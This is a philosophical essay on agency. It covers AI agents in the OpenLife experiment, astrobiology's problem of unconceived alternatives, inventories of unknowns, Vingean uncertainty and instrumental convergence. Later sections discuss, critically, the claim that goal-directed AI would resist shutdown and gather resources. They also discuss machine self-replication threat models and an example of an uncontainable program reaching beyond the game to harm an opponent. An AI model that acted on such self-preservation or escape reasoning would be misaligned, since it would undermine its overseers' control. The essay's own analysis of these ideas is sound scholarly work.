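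Death by running out of money is also reversible. The agent's files remain as they were, and if someone adds money a year later, it can carry on from the same point. Jaeger observes that one can store an algorithm and reload it indefinitely without affecting its performance. A bankrupt agent is more like a dormant bacterial spore than a dead bacterium, and it is sturdier than a spore because anyone can copy its files. The rule also wasn't final in practice, because the researchers introduced the allowance to keep the agents going when they could not support themselves.

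The timing also suggests that the new prompt affected the agents' behaviour more than the threat of death did, although other things changed during the same weeks. The agents already had a budget before the April changes, when they did little on their own initiative. They were still acting spontaneously after the allowance had removed most of the financial pressure. A better experiment would compare agents with the budget rule, the new prompt, both, and neither.

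So the budget, as OpenLife used it, imitates a norm. The files are a better candidate for a real one. Each session reads a self-description and rewrites it for the next, a little like the smoker whose habit keeps renewing itself. Unlike a habit, though, a file doesn't fade when it is neglected. The researchers could change this by deleting any file that an agent had not renewed within a week. They would have written that rule too, but the agent's pattern of activity would then disappear unless the agent kept it up. If norms depend on precariousness, deleting files could therefore bring an agent closer to having a norm of its own. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the theory as well as the idea that the machine could have norms.

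### Two forecasts

If machines ever maintain themselves, it might be because capable machines need to. One forecast holds that robust agency will require an actively maintained self. In a changing or hostile environment, a system can't think about everything, so it has to judge which problems are worth the effort. That requires something lasting that makes the effort and gets the benefits. A system that keeps learning must also keep its new habits consistent with its old ones. Developers who want adaptable machines would then build machines that maintain a self, whether or not they meant to.

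The OpenLife agents offer this forecast some support, since they started keeping records of whom to trust after an outsider misled one of them. However, such records are useful for almost any goal, and an agent can keep them without producing any of its own parts. The agent's operators can also do the rest of the upkeep, by restoring damaged files, checking incoming messages and paying the bills. So far, models have become capable without learning to maintain themselves. Masumori and colleagues report that a model that competently solves an assigned problem is markedly worse at finding problems whose solution would help it persist.

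Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, makes almost the opposite forecast. He thinks the threshold to watch for is when machines begin to harvest energy and reproduce, however unintelligent they are. Bacteria and insects were agents long before anything could reason, and zebra mussels are a very damaging invasive species without being intelligent. He proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from taking energy directly from their environment, and energy audits of digital systems to detect any agency that had emerged unnoticed. If an audit found any, he would try to contain it by adapting the methods used against epidemics.

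Inspectors could apply these standards without guessing at a machine's motives. But a solar-powered garden lamp also takes energy from its environment, so reproduction must be the more important part of the test. The standards would also miss a program that buys what it needs. The OpenLife agents, for example, take no energy directly from their surroundings. They pay for computing, and other people run the power stations. If such agents earned enough to rent more servers and copy themselves, an energy audit might not distinguish them from other paying customers.

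By Hossaini's criterion, that program would resemble a virus, which he doesn't count as alive because it depends on its host. But viruses cause epidemics, and he accepts that computer viruses could become dangerous if they began to mutate. A machine could therefore fail every test of self-maintenance and still spread in ways nobody wanted.

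## Describing an unknown agent by what is not known about it

Suppose a spacecraft finds a dark object the size of a van among the asteroids. Its surface warms by two degrees every 31 hours, and when the spacecraft shines a lamp on it, the object slowly turns one face towards the lamp. Nobody knows whether it repairs itself, or what would count as failure for it. This is an artefact of unknown origin, and investigators would need to know much more about it before they could classify it under any definition of agency.

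In the meantime, people will want some description of it. They could guess at its features, starting with who made it and why. Or they could draw up an inventory of unknowns, which lists what they do not know about the object, and in what way they do not know it. No single text states the whole argument for doing this, but one can assemble it from several:

1. All known agents come from one history. The philosopher Cleland, in *The Quest for a Universal Theory of Life*, makes this point about living things, and extending it to agents is a further step.
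2. Specific predictions about an unfamiliar agent tend to copy that history. Primordial Scoop's *Universal Theory of Life, a debate* (2021) has a similar complaint about definitions of life, that any list of conditions probably records what people find important in the one example they know. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence of Life Detection*, describe cases where scientists failed to imagine the right explanation.
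3. A prediction with more details has more ways to be wrong. This is ordinary probability.
4. A list of unknowns stays true until somebody learns more, and it shows what to find out. Vickers and colleagues come close to this when they ask scientists to state how far anyone has explored the possible explanations.

### One example of life

Before chemists had a theory of molecules, anyone who wanted to define water could only list its noticeable properties, such as being wet, tasteless and good for thirst. Such a list lets in liquids that merely resemble water, and different people will list different properties. Cleland and Chyba (2002) argue in *Defining 'Life'* that biologists who try to define life are in the same position. A definition based on metabolism has trouble excluding fire, one based on thermodynamics has trouble excluding crystals, and one based on Darwinian evolution has trouble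 including the sterile mule. They expect the disagreement to continue until there is a general theory of living systems, and they allow that there may never be one.

Life on Earth may not be enough to build such a theory on. All of it descends from one common ancestor, so biologists have only one example, which they call the N = 1 problem. In a later chapter, quoted in University of Colorado Boulder's *Can we define 'life'?*, Cleland and Chyba add that one cannot logically generalise from a single example. Cleland also thinks that theorists have not used this example well, because since Aristotle they have mostly thought about plants and animals, which appeared late and are much less common than microbes.

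Agents are a wider class than living things, but the thermostats, robots, firms and language models in it are not independent examples. People built the thermostats and robots, firms consist of people, and language models learned from human writing. A better reason to generalize from the sample is that evolution has sometimes reached the same result more than once. Squid and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, which is some evidence that such eyes are useful wherever there is light and something to look at. But squid and vertebrates share a planet, a biochemistry and a distant ancestor, so this is weak evidence about anything that shares none of them with us.

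Assumptions taken from Earth have already affected one search for life. In 1976 the two Viking landers tested the soil of Mars for signs of microbial metabolism. The head of Viking's biology team later wrote that the data from one experiment would almost certainly have counted as presumptive evidence of biology if the landers had sent back nothing else. But another instrument detected no organic molecules, which strongly influenced the scientists who rejected a biological explanation. That instrument was not designed to look for life, and according to Cleland and Chyba, it would probably have missed about a million bacterial cells per gram of soil. The soil may well have been lifeless, but the failure to detect organic molecules was poor evidence for that.

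The single-example problem also affects definitions of agency based on self-maintenance. Cleland finds two ideas behind the usual definitions of life, that living things maintain their own organisation and that they reproduce. She traces both to Aristotle and suspects that they hold biology back. Physicists once explained motion by impetus, an inner principle that keeps a body moving, and made little progress towards a general theory until Newton worked with inertia. She may be wrong about biology, and an idea isn't false because it is old. But theorists of self-maintenance developed their account largely by studying cells, so even a definition that names no material could take its overall form from bacteria.

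### Explanations nobody has thought of

Scientists often infer that something is a sign of life because no lifeless process they know of could produce it. The inference fails if there is a lifeless process they haven't thought of, which philosophers call the problem of unconceived alternatives. Vickers and colleagues give these cases:

- In 1957 the astronomer William Sinton found that certain wavelengths were missing from the light of Mars, and argued that this made plant life there "extremely likely". The cause was deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in the Earth's own atmosphere.
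- In 1996 McKay and colleagues argued that the features of a Martian meteorite, taken as a package, were evidence of ancient microbes. Other researchers gradually found lifeless explanations, and in 2022 Steele and colleagues traced the features to reactions between water and rock on early Mars.
- In 2016 Nutman and colleagues ruled out a lifeless origin for 3.7-billion-year-old structures in Greenland that looked like stromatolites, the layered mounds that microbes build. Two years later Allwood and colleagues explained them by the deformation and chemical alteration of layered rock. Nutman and colleagues still defend their view.

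Vickers and colleagues chose these cases as warnings, so the cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. But no claim to have found life beyond Earth has been generally accepted, so there are no successes to compare them with. *Climates of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (2026) states that nobody has a complete list of the non-living processes that occur in space. *Searching for Life-As-We-Don't-Know-It* (2026) reports that astronomers are finding new ways to detect life more slowly than they are discovering how lifeless planets can produce the usual signs of it.

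This does more than recommend caution, because it makes the probability of life hard to calculate. Let L be the hypothesis that a planet has life. Let E be the discovery that its air contains large amounts of oxygen and methane together, a combination that would not last unless something kept replenishing it. Bayes' rule gives

P(L | E) = P(E | L) P(L) / [P(E | L) P(L) + P(E | not L) P(not L)]

The troublesome term is P(E | not L), the probability of finding this combination on a lifeless planet. Suppose that P(L) is 0.1 and P(E | L) is 0.5. The probability of life is then about 98% if P(E | not L) is 0.001, but only 10% if it is 0.5.

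Vickers and colleagues think the responsible answer to anyone who asks for this number is "We just don't know; we haven't done the research". They object to using 0.5 to express having no idea, because nobody has reason to think the true value is anywhere near 0.5. An interval would be more honest, and for someone with no idea at all it would have to run from 0 to 1. In the example, that puts the probability of life between 5% and 100%.

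The same gap undermines a seven-point scale that Green and colleagues proposed in 2021 for reporting confidence in a discovery of life. A finding can reach level 4 once scientists have shown that every known non-biological source is implausible. That would justify great confidence if many teams had spent decades looking for such sources, but hardly any if nobody had started. Vickers and colleagues prefer to follow the climate scientists of the IPCC, who rate both how robust the evidence is and how far experts agree. The rating is undefined until experts have debated the finding. Agreement is a rough guide, since a whole profession can overlook the same explanation, but waiting for the debate at least gives someone time to think of it.

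Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, imagines a laser that spells out π to 100 places in binary pulses. Astronomers who saw it could be confident that technology produced the signal, but they would not know whether the sender was alive, how many senders there were or what the signal was for.

### The price of detail

A forecaster describes the object among the asteroids by five features and gives each a 70% chance of being right. If the features are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. So even though the forecaster is fairly confident about each feature, they should expect at least one to be wrong about five times in six.

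Real features are seldom independent. If makers who live in groups are also likelier to send messages, then being right about the groups raises the chance of being right about the messages. With five features at 70% each, the chance that all are right could be as high as 70%, if they always occur together, or as low as zero, if at least one is always missing. The 17% figure is therefore only an illustration, but adding a feature can never make the whole description more probable. What people know about which features go together also comes from Earth, where the builders of complicated machines live in groups and use language, and nobody knows whether those features go together anywhere else.

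An inventory of unknowns avoids the multiplication. "Nobody knows how hot its core is" and "nobody knows what it responds to" are both true whatever the answers turn out to be, and adding a third item doesn't make the description less likely to be true. But "we know nothing about it" is also true, and it helps no one. An inventory is useful only if its items are specific enough to prompt someone to investigate.

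### Three kinds of unknown

Sometimes people know the scale on which a property is measured but not its value. Vickers and colleagues point to charts by Harrison and colleagues that plot the conditions life on Earth can survive, on axes such as temperature, acidity and pressure. The charts more or less show which combinations nobody has explored. The temperature of the object's core is the same kind of unknown. Investigators can put limits on it before they measure it, and they know what instrument to build.

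In other cases the investigator lacks the scale itself. A naturalist in 1900 could have recorded the colour and brightness of everything around a honeybee and still not known how it found its way home. Bees navigate partly by the polarisation of skylight (the direction in which its waves vibrate), which human eyes hardly register, so the naturalist would not have thought to list it as an unknown. Richard Ngo gives a similar example about options in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. Someone who asked 200 years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could have compared it with every science they knew or could imagine, and would very likely have left out computer science. An investigator can sometimes tell that a scale is missing, because the behaviour varies while everything on their list stays the same.

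The third possibility is that the question doesn't apply. Ngo's example is "how heavy is phlogiston?" Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and since there is no such substance, the question has no right answer. "How many individuals is it?" may not apply to the object either. The question has an answer for a flock of sheep, but it is already hard to answer for a beehive, or for the robot Herbert, whose control layers each satisfied one definition of an agent. The object might have parts that respond separately to some things and together to others, so that any count would mislead. Investigators can then ask what they wanted the number for. If they wanted to know how many messages to send, they can find out which parts respond separately without settling how many individuals there are.

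People cannot always tell which kind of unknown they are dealing with. Phlogiston does not exist, but a chemist who believed in it would have regarded its weight as a missing value on a known scale. The labels in an inventory of unknowns are therefore open to correction too.

### The inventory beside a forecast

One forecast for the object contains five claims: living makers built it; a single machine intelligence runs it; that intelligence wakes every 31 hours to take readings; it is collecting information about the solar system for its makers; and it is peaceful. The table shows an inventory next to these claims.

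| Forecast | What nobody knows | Kind of unknown | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living makers built it | Whether something built it or it grew | The question may not apply | Check old impact marks for signs of repair |
| One intelligence runs it | How many individuals it is | The question may not apply | Light small areas in turn and see which parts respond together |
| It wakes every 31 hours | How long its slowest cycle is | Value on a known scale | Keep recording for years |
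| It collects information about the solar system | Which properties of its surroundings affect it | The scale may be missing | Repeat the lamp test under matching conditions and look for differences |
| It is peaceful | How much energy it could release, and how fast | Value on a known scale | Estimate its mass, spin and composition from a distance |

The last row deliberately shifts from whether the object is peaceful to whether it could suddenly release a large amount of energy. The first question may have no answer, because the object may have no attitude to people or no means of noticing them. Such a release would endanger the spacecraft whatever the object's attitude, and engineers know how to estimate energy.

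The forecast has some value because it suggests an experiment somebody could run. If the object wakes to take readings, it should perhaps behave differently when there is something new to measure. It makes sense to treat each of the five claims as a hypothesis and test it separately, but it would be a mistake to plan the mission as if all five were true.

Investigators can still use what they know about the object while listing what they don't. It obeys the same physics as everything else. If it turns out to be an agent under the 2009 definition, they may also assume that it meets that definition's three conditions. Other theorists make further claims, such as that nearly any agent has a use for energy, or that one can sometimes predict an agent's success without predicting its moves, but those claims need separate arguments.

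### Searching without a chemistry

Astrobiologists have the most practice at looking for something without knowing what it is made of. Bartlett and Wong (2020), in *Defining Lyfe in the Universe*, keep the word "life" for the kind found on Earth. They use "lyfe", which they pronounce "loif", for any system that does four things, whatever its materials:

- **Dissipation.** It lives off some imbalance in its surroundings, such as a difference in chemical energy.
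- **Autocatalysis.** Its size or numbers grow exponentially when conditions are ideal.
- **Homeostasis.** It keeps important internal quantities within limits.
- **Learning.** It records and processes information about itself and its surroundings, and acts on that information in ways that help it survive or spread.

"Defining Lyfe in the Universe" compares searching with NASA's working definition of life, a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, to playing darts by aiming only at the bullseye. The bullseye is small and isn't the highest-scoring part of the board. The paper uses "sublyfe" for anything that performs some but not all of the four functions that define lyfe. That would presumably include a flame, which dissipates energy and can spread faster and faster through dry grass but records nothing. The paper also allows for "super-lyfe", which would perform all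 four functions and a fifth that nobody has yet described.

Bartlett and Wong admit that they derived the four functions from life on Earth. A referee of their paper wondered how these differed from the classical list of homeostasis, growth, reproduction and so on. The four are broader, since learning covers much more than Darwinian evolution, but Bartlett and Wong still call them necessary and sufficient. A machine that repaired itself for a billion years without growing or multiplying would fail the autocatalysis requirement, yet it isn't obvious that a search for unfamiliar life should exclude it.

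Bartlett and Wong also prefer to judge whole ecosystems or planets. A virus alone performs none of the four functions. Viruses together with bacteria and nutrients multiply and dissipate energy, and in an evolving biosphere they also learn, so the verdict depends on where one draws the boundary. Bartlett and Wong therefore consider the old argument about whether a virus is alive irrelevant. This approach is less helpful for a single object whose ecosystem, if it has one, is somewhere else.

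The assembly index measures what living systems make, without describing the systems themselves. It is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build something from basic parts, when anything already built can be used again. For example, FLAMINGO has eight different letters, so it takes seven joins. ANANANAN also has eight letters but takes only three joins (A + N, AN + AN, and ANAN + ANAN). For a molecule, the basic parts are chemical bonds, and chemists can estimate the index with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces.

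A molecule with a high index might form once by luck, but many copies of it suggest that something keeps making it. In 2021 Marshall, Cronin and colleagues tested this on biological samples, meteorites, simple chemical mixtures and samples whose origin they did not know. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) reports that in these tests every molecule with an index above 15 and more than 10,000 copies came from life. The method is useful because it turns a question about unknown biochemistry into a value on a known scale.

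However, the threshold of 15 is based on what chemists have examined so far, and nobody has derived it from the laws of chemistry. *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025) invites chemists to make molecules with a high index in one pot, without life. It mentions that tryptophan, an amino acid with an index of 14, can already form that way. A successful experiment would raise the threshold. Kipping questions whether anyone can be certain what lifeless matter cannot do while our understanding of nature is incomplete, which is the problem of unconceived alternatives again.

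The index can also miss life. *Elemental Stoichiometry as an Ecological Biosignature with Applications to Life Detection* (2026) warns that nearly all the molecules that planetary missions could detect fall below the threshold, so failing to find a high index would be weak evidence that life is absent. *Molecular diversity as a biosignature* (2025) uses a measure that does not depend on a few complicated molecules. It compares the statistical spread of the molecules in each sample and finds that samples from living things are consistently more diverse. Neither measure can identify an agent, since even a dead leaf is full of complicated molecules. If the object among the asteroids had a high index, investigators could reasonably suspect that life was involved in its history, but they would still not know whether the object itself did anything.

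### Whether the list can guide action

Negative theologians held that people can truly say only what God is not. A list of what is not known about an object may seem similar, modest and accurate but no help to someone who has to decide whether to approach it. Ngo concedes much of this. He thinks people should allow for possibilities they cannot conceive, but admits that it is hard to act on them.

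Kipping's work is a good counterexample, because in it an admission of ignorance changes the design of an experiment. Let *f* be the fraction of planets with a sign that life produced, and let *C* be the probability that something lifeless produces the same sign. The chance that a planet shows the sign is then

1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *C*)

If 60% of planets show the sign, life could be responsible for all of it (*f* = 0.6, *C* = 0) or for none (*f* = 0, *C* = 0.6). Examining more planets of the same sort would measure the 60% more precisely but would not show which explanation is right. Kipping calculates that if astronomers assume as little as possible about *f* and *C*, they need at least about 10,000 planets before any result can be strong evidence of life (odds of more than 10 to 1 from the data). The survey planned for the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a future space telescope, would cover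 about 25.

He suggests dividing the planets into two groups, one much likelier to have life than the other. If lifeless causes are equally common in both, an excess of signs in one group points to life, even though nobody knows what the lifeless causes are. With 24 planets, 24% of the possible outcomes would then be strong evidence of life, and with 76 or more planets at least half would be. Two such groups are hard to find, since warmth and water might also help the lifeless chemistry. But this is a specific problem that astronomers can work on, and it would not have come up if they had simply assumed a value for *C*.

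A commenter on Ngo's post proposed the simpler approach of naming the circumstances in which one's model would break down. For example, investigators who think sunlight drives the object's 31-hour cycle could write down in advance that they will give up this idea if the cycle continues unchanged in shadow. They can do this without knowing what explanation would replace it.

The comparison with theology is fair for some entries. *Extraterrestrial and Other to Humans Unobservable and Incomprehensible Forms of Cognition* (2025) argues that humans may be unable to perceive or comprehend certain forms of life. That may be true, but the entry "may be incomprehensible" is of little use and should stay out of the inventory unless someone can say what would count as a sign of it.

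### Whose questions they are

People choose the questions in an inventory, so the questions reflect human categories. Anyone who asks what the object wants, how many of it there are and whether it is hostile has already pictured something like an animal or a ship's crew. The inventory could then be based on the one known history, as a forecast is, but less obviously.

Borrowed categories can't be avoided altogether, but they usually do less harm in a question than in an answer. If a team decides that the object is one individual, it will read everything the object does as the act of one individual. Writing "how many individuals, if the question applies" instead gives the team a reason to notice when two parts behave differently. Cleland recommends a similar use of familiar life in searches. Her tentative criteria pick out anomalies for scientists to study more closely, and don't decide what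 is alive. These anomalies resemble known life in some ways and differ from it in unexpected ways.

The objection still holds in one respect, because an inventory cannot contain a category that nobody has. Having a chemist, an entomologist and a submarine engineer write separate lists can help, since they will overlook different things. But they are all human, so they may also overlook some of the same things, and the entries for missing scales will still be blank.

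### Even odds

People who have to act without knowing what an object is like may treat the options as equally likely when nothing favours one over another, but the probabilities they get depend on how they list the options. If the options are "hostile" and "not hostile", the chance that the object is hostile is one half. If the options are "hostile", "friendly" and "indifferent", the chance is one third, even though nobody has learned anything new about the object.

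Conclusions in more careful work can similarly depend on how ignorance is represented. Suppose a survey of *N* planets finds no signs of life. One standard choice is to treat every value of *f* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The data then favour "no signs of life anywhere" over "some" by *N* + 1 to 1, which reaches 10 to 1 after 9 planets. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1. The ratio is then only about √(π*N*) to 1, and Kipping finds that it takes 32 planets to reach 10 to 1. Statisticians commonly use both priors to represent knowing very little, but a survey of 25 planets could provide strong evidence that the sign is absent only under the first.

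An inventory doesn't have this problem as long as it only lists unknowns, because "unknown" does not mean "equally likely". But someone who allows every probability of hostility between 0 and 1 will still have to allow the whole range after any evidence short of proof, since evidence shifts the probabilities within the range without narrowing it. People eventually need numbers, or a way to manage without them. Gillen argues in *Ascertaining the Uncertainty in Astrobiology* that unknown probabilities limit the usual methods of calculating the best choice but do not make decisions impossible.

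One workable approach is to divide the options in several ways and see whether the decision changes. Suppose leaving the object where it is means a loss of 1 unit in research, and bringing home a hostile object means a loss of 10. If the probability that the object is hostile is one half, the expected loss from bringing it home is 5, and if the probability is one third, it is about 3.3. Both are more than 1, so the object should stay where it is, and nobody has to settle how many options there are. If leaving it there means a loss of 4 units, it should stay when the probability is one half but be brought home when it is one third. The choice then depends on how somebody happened to word the options, and it would be better to spend the money on finding out how much energy the object can release.

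## What can still be expected of an agent whose actions cannot be predicted

A weak chess player facing a world champion can't predict the champion's next move but can be nearly certain of losing. A list of unknowns that recorded every doubtful move would be accurate but would leave out this expected result, the most useful fact about the game. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, knew it would try to win even though they couldn't predict its moves. If they had been able to, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves.

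Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines *Vingean uncertainty* as being unsure which actions a more capable agent will take but fairly sure of the outcome it will reach. The term comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a mind much more intelligent than his own. An editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

### Two opponents with the same odds

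Suppose a novice playing Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of the program's legal moves before it moves. Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The novice assigns the same probabilities to the next move of either opponent, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue.

Suppose the novice assigns a 2% chance to moves that seem to throw away the queen. If the novice is well calibrated, Deep Blue makes such moves about 2% of the time, but only when losing the queen leads to something better that the novice can't see. RandomBlue makes them just as often, whether or not they work. If it has a 2% chance of making one on each of 40 moves, it will throw away its queen in about 55% of games (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

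The novice should expect to do worse than before when Deep Blue makes a surprising move, but better when RandomBlue makes one. The novice can't work out this difference from the probabilities of single moves, and following every possible game to its end would take far more computing power than a person has.

### What the prediction depends on

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. He has to assume that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city.

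The chess prediction similarly requires knowing the player's goal, and it also requires a gap in skill. If Kasparov were trying to let a child win, his skill would make the child's victory almost certain. If he were playing an equal opponent, knowing that he wanted to win would do little to help us predict the result.

One commenter on the essay objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, the hole at the bottom, and nobody considers gravity intelligent. Another replied that the probabilities of each bounce are enough to work out that the ball will reach the hole, but that to predict Kasparov's win, the novice has to know what Kasparov is trying to do, because the novice can't work it out from his probabilities for each chess move.

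A thermostat is a better counterexample. Anyone who knows its setting can predict the room's temperature but not when the heater will run, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Knowing the goal does help with the prediction here, but the unpredictable switching doesn't come from any cleverness in the thermostat. So a predictable outcome reached by unpredictable steps is weak evidence of intelligence.

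Skill must also be able to affect the outcome. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. AI Impacts, a research group, concludes that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent can reach only a low level of skill at tasks where success depends on predicting chaotic motion. This limit matters less when the agent can keep correcting its course, as the airport driver can. Someone who expects an unfamiliar agent to succeed therefore needs to know something about its task as well as its abilities.

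### Options that nobody has imagined

A novice can list a chess program's legal moves, but not all the plans it might be following. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses "cognitive uncontainability" for cases where people cannot effectively imagine or search an agent's options within some domain. In an example from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, the program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

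An uncontainable agent need not be more capable than the people watching it. It might search among possibilities that humans handle badly, and so keep surprising them while doing worse than they would. In that case, its surprising actions are no reason to expect it to succeed.

In a small, closed domain, even a more intelligent agent may have nothing new to try. The best possible player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But every game takes place in the larger world. If the player were a program that could use its circuits as a radio to reach the internet, it could pay a bystander to attack its opponent.

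The stronger form of uncontainability involves facts the observer doesn't know. People in the eleventh century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but they would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work. An investigator in that position faces the kind of unknown where the scale itself is missing.

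*Strong uncontainability* gives arguments on both sides about how often to expect this. People know some domains well, and the laws of chemistry limit what even a very intelligent agent could do with chemicals. But people in the tenth century could not have set limits on twentieth-century technology, and we have no special reason to think we are the first generation to know the true laws. Both arguments have some force. Alchemists never made gold by chemical reactions, but physicists have made tiny amounts from other elements by nuclear reactions, so the limit held only within chemistry. Any claim about what an unknown agent cannot do should therefore name the domain it covers.

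### Agency as a gap between two minds

One proposal defines an agent by this pattern. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows, and perhaps more. He expects her actions to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He can't predict what she will do, so he can narrow his expectations only by asking what would serve her goals. Alice then has "Vingean agency" for Bob.

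Theories of rational choice usually describe an agent by its beliefs and goals, but Bob hardly needs to track Alice's beliefs. If she likes cheese and turns left, he can conclude that the cheese is probably on the left.

As with Dennett's intentional stance, the difficulty is that Alice's agency depends on the observer's limitations. She would stop being an agent if Bob became able to compute everything she will do. One reply is that the same is true of all abstractions. We can predict that a helium balloon will rise either by comparing the densities of the gases or by calculating the motion of every molecule. The second method would make density unnecessary, but this is no objection to the concept of density.

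The reply shows that the notion can be useful even if a better-informed observer could do without it. But the comparison is not exact. A balloon still has a density when somebody tracks its molecules, whereas *E. coli* would, by this definition, have become less of an agent as biologists learned how its receptors work. A defender could say that a system is an agent if it has Vingean agency from some perspective, including one less informed than ours. People who know how ants find food can still usefully assume that ants simply find it. But to a sufficiently ignorant observer, a thermostat would count too. Vingean agency is better understood as a relation between an observer and a system, and is a clear case of frame dependence.

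A further problem with applying this to an agent of unknown origin is that Bob assumed Alice knows everything he knows. The object among the asteroids might be far better than people at engineering and still not know what a spacecraft is. However intelligent it was, it couldn't infer facts for which it had no evidence. Investigators who assumed that every odd movement was part of a superior plan could therefore misinterpret a mistake.

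### A machine with no known purpose

In all these cases the observer knows the goal. In *Recognizing Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what an observer can conclude without knowing it. He imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a machine of gleaming metal, with meshing gears and cables that carry large currents without resistance. He has no idea what the machine does, but he thinks he can still recognise it as the product of intelligence.

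This is puzzling if intelligence is the ability to hit a narrow target, since the observer doesn't know the target. Yudkowsky answers that the parts solve problems that arise for many goals. Hard metal keeps its shape, which helps with any task that lasts. Gears carry force from one place to another, while most random shapes turning against one another would jam or fly apart. The observer can see that the gears carry force without knowing what they drive.

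The argument depends on the aliens' goals having some regularity. If their goals changed at random from moment to moment, a durable machine would be no use to them, and an observer could not tell their behaviour from noise. Yudkowsky accepts this and says that needs such as transmitting force are not universal. His conclusion applies only to agents whose goals are fairly stable across times and places.

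Several commenters compared this with William Paley's argument that living things must have a designer, as a watch does. Darwin's theory showed how selection could produce such complicated structures without a designer. Selection has even produced gears, which young planthoppers (jumping insects) use to keep their hind legs moving together. The metal machine might be the work of creatures that build by instinct, as bees build combs. A comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Recognizing Intelligence* proposes checking this by looking at more of the machines, which should all be rather similar if instinct produced them.

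Recognising design also requires knowledge of what happens without it. As Wolfram Science's *Recognizing artifacts* points out, it can take specific knowledge to tell that a regular crystal was not cut, or that the wind made a pattern in sand. A twelve-sided salt crystal would be good evidence that something had shaped it, but only to somebody who knew that salt naturally forms cubes. On an alien planet, we would again face the problem that a natural process nobody has thought of may have produced what we see.

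So the argument can support the claim that some process, whether intelligence or selection, favoured objects that do a certain job. It doesn't show that the machine's makers still exist, or that the machine itself is an agent, since a watch also does a job and isn't one.

### Goals that serve other goals

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some goals, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, help with almost anything else an agent might want. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an efficient goal-directed system would try to improve itself, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, even without being programmed to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the argument and combined it with the claim that an agent at any level of intelligence could have almost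 any final goal.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can still predict some of its instrumental goals, provided the agent is at least minimally rational in choosing means to its ends. This is the most direct challenge to the view that one should list what is unknown instead of predicting.

Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, applies the idea to any technologically advanced extraterrestrial civilisation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

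1. The civilisation is an intelligent agent with some final goals, which nobody on Earth can know.
2. Whatever those goals are, it will try to preserve itself and gather resources.
3. Materials cost too much to transport between stars, so what it wants from elsewhere is information.
4. The greatest threats to it come from other civilisations, and it can never be sure that no stronger one is within reach.
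5. It will therefore hide, watch other inhabited planets in secret, and destroy any civilisation that becomes too dangerous.

Lane infers that people will receive no deliberate beacon and see no sign of widespread colonisation. He estimates that self-copying probes travelling at 1% of the speed of light could spread through the galaxy in about five million years. He also argues that such a civilisation is probably active on or near Earth (Lane 2025).

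The second premise should be rejected. Lane calls it "self-evident" that any agent would act to continue existing, but the hunger striker and the robot that takes itself apart to mend a dam are agents that sometimes do the opposite. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that the argument skips a step, since survival can help an agent reach one of its goals without serving all of them taken together. A father who wants to see his daughter grow up has a reason to stay out of a burning house, but he has a stronger reason to go in if she is inside.

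Even agents that want to survive may not put survival above everything else. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that something can be useful for many goals without being likely to be pursued, and that its usefulness implies even less about how far an agent will go to get it. Most people want money, but few devote their lives to getting as much as possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also objects that arguments for instrumental convergence tend to imagine a single overriding goal that determines everything else the agent does, whereas biological intelligence is organised differently.

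Lane's treatment of final goals is a further weakness. He says that nobody can know them, then sets them aside because they are unlikely to affect people unless they concern less advanced civilisations. But a civilisation that valued company or teaching would have such goals, and it might well send a beacon. His hypothesis is also hard to test, because a civilisation skilled at hiding would leave much the same evidence as no civilisation at all.

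A weaker claim still holds despite these objections. If an agent can see that its survival would serve its goals overall, and it can survive without giving up much, an observer should expect it to try. But to use that claim, the observer needs to know something about the agent's goals and abilities.

### Ideas that are hard to avoid

Other arguments concern how an unknown agent thinks. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a "sparseness principle" in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). It holds that if two fairly simple processes produce similar things, those things will tend to be identical, because there are so few simple processes. He inferred from this that any evolving intelligence would come across certain ideas, including arithmetic.

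Minsky's evidence was a search through Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers defined by short lists of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow wrote down the possible machines in order, starting with the shortest lists. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all lengthened a string of symbols by one, over and over. Minsky saw this as the beginning of counting. He argued that machines that counted in a different way would be so much more complicated that an evolving mind would find the simple ones first.

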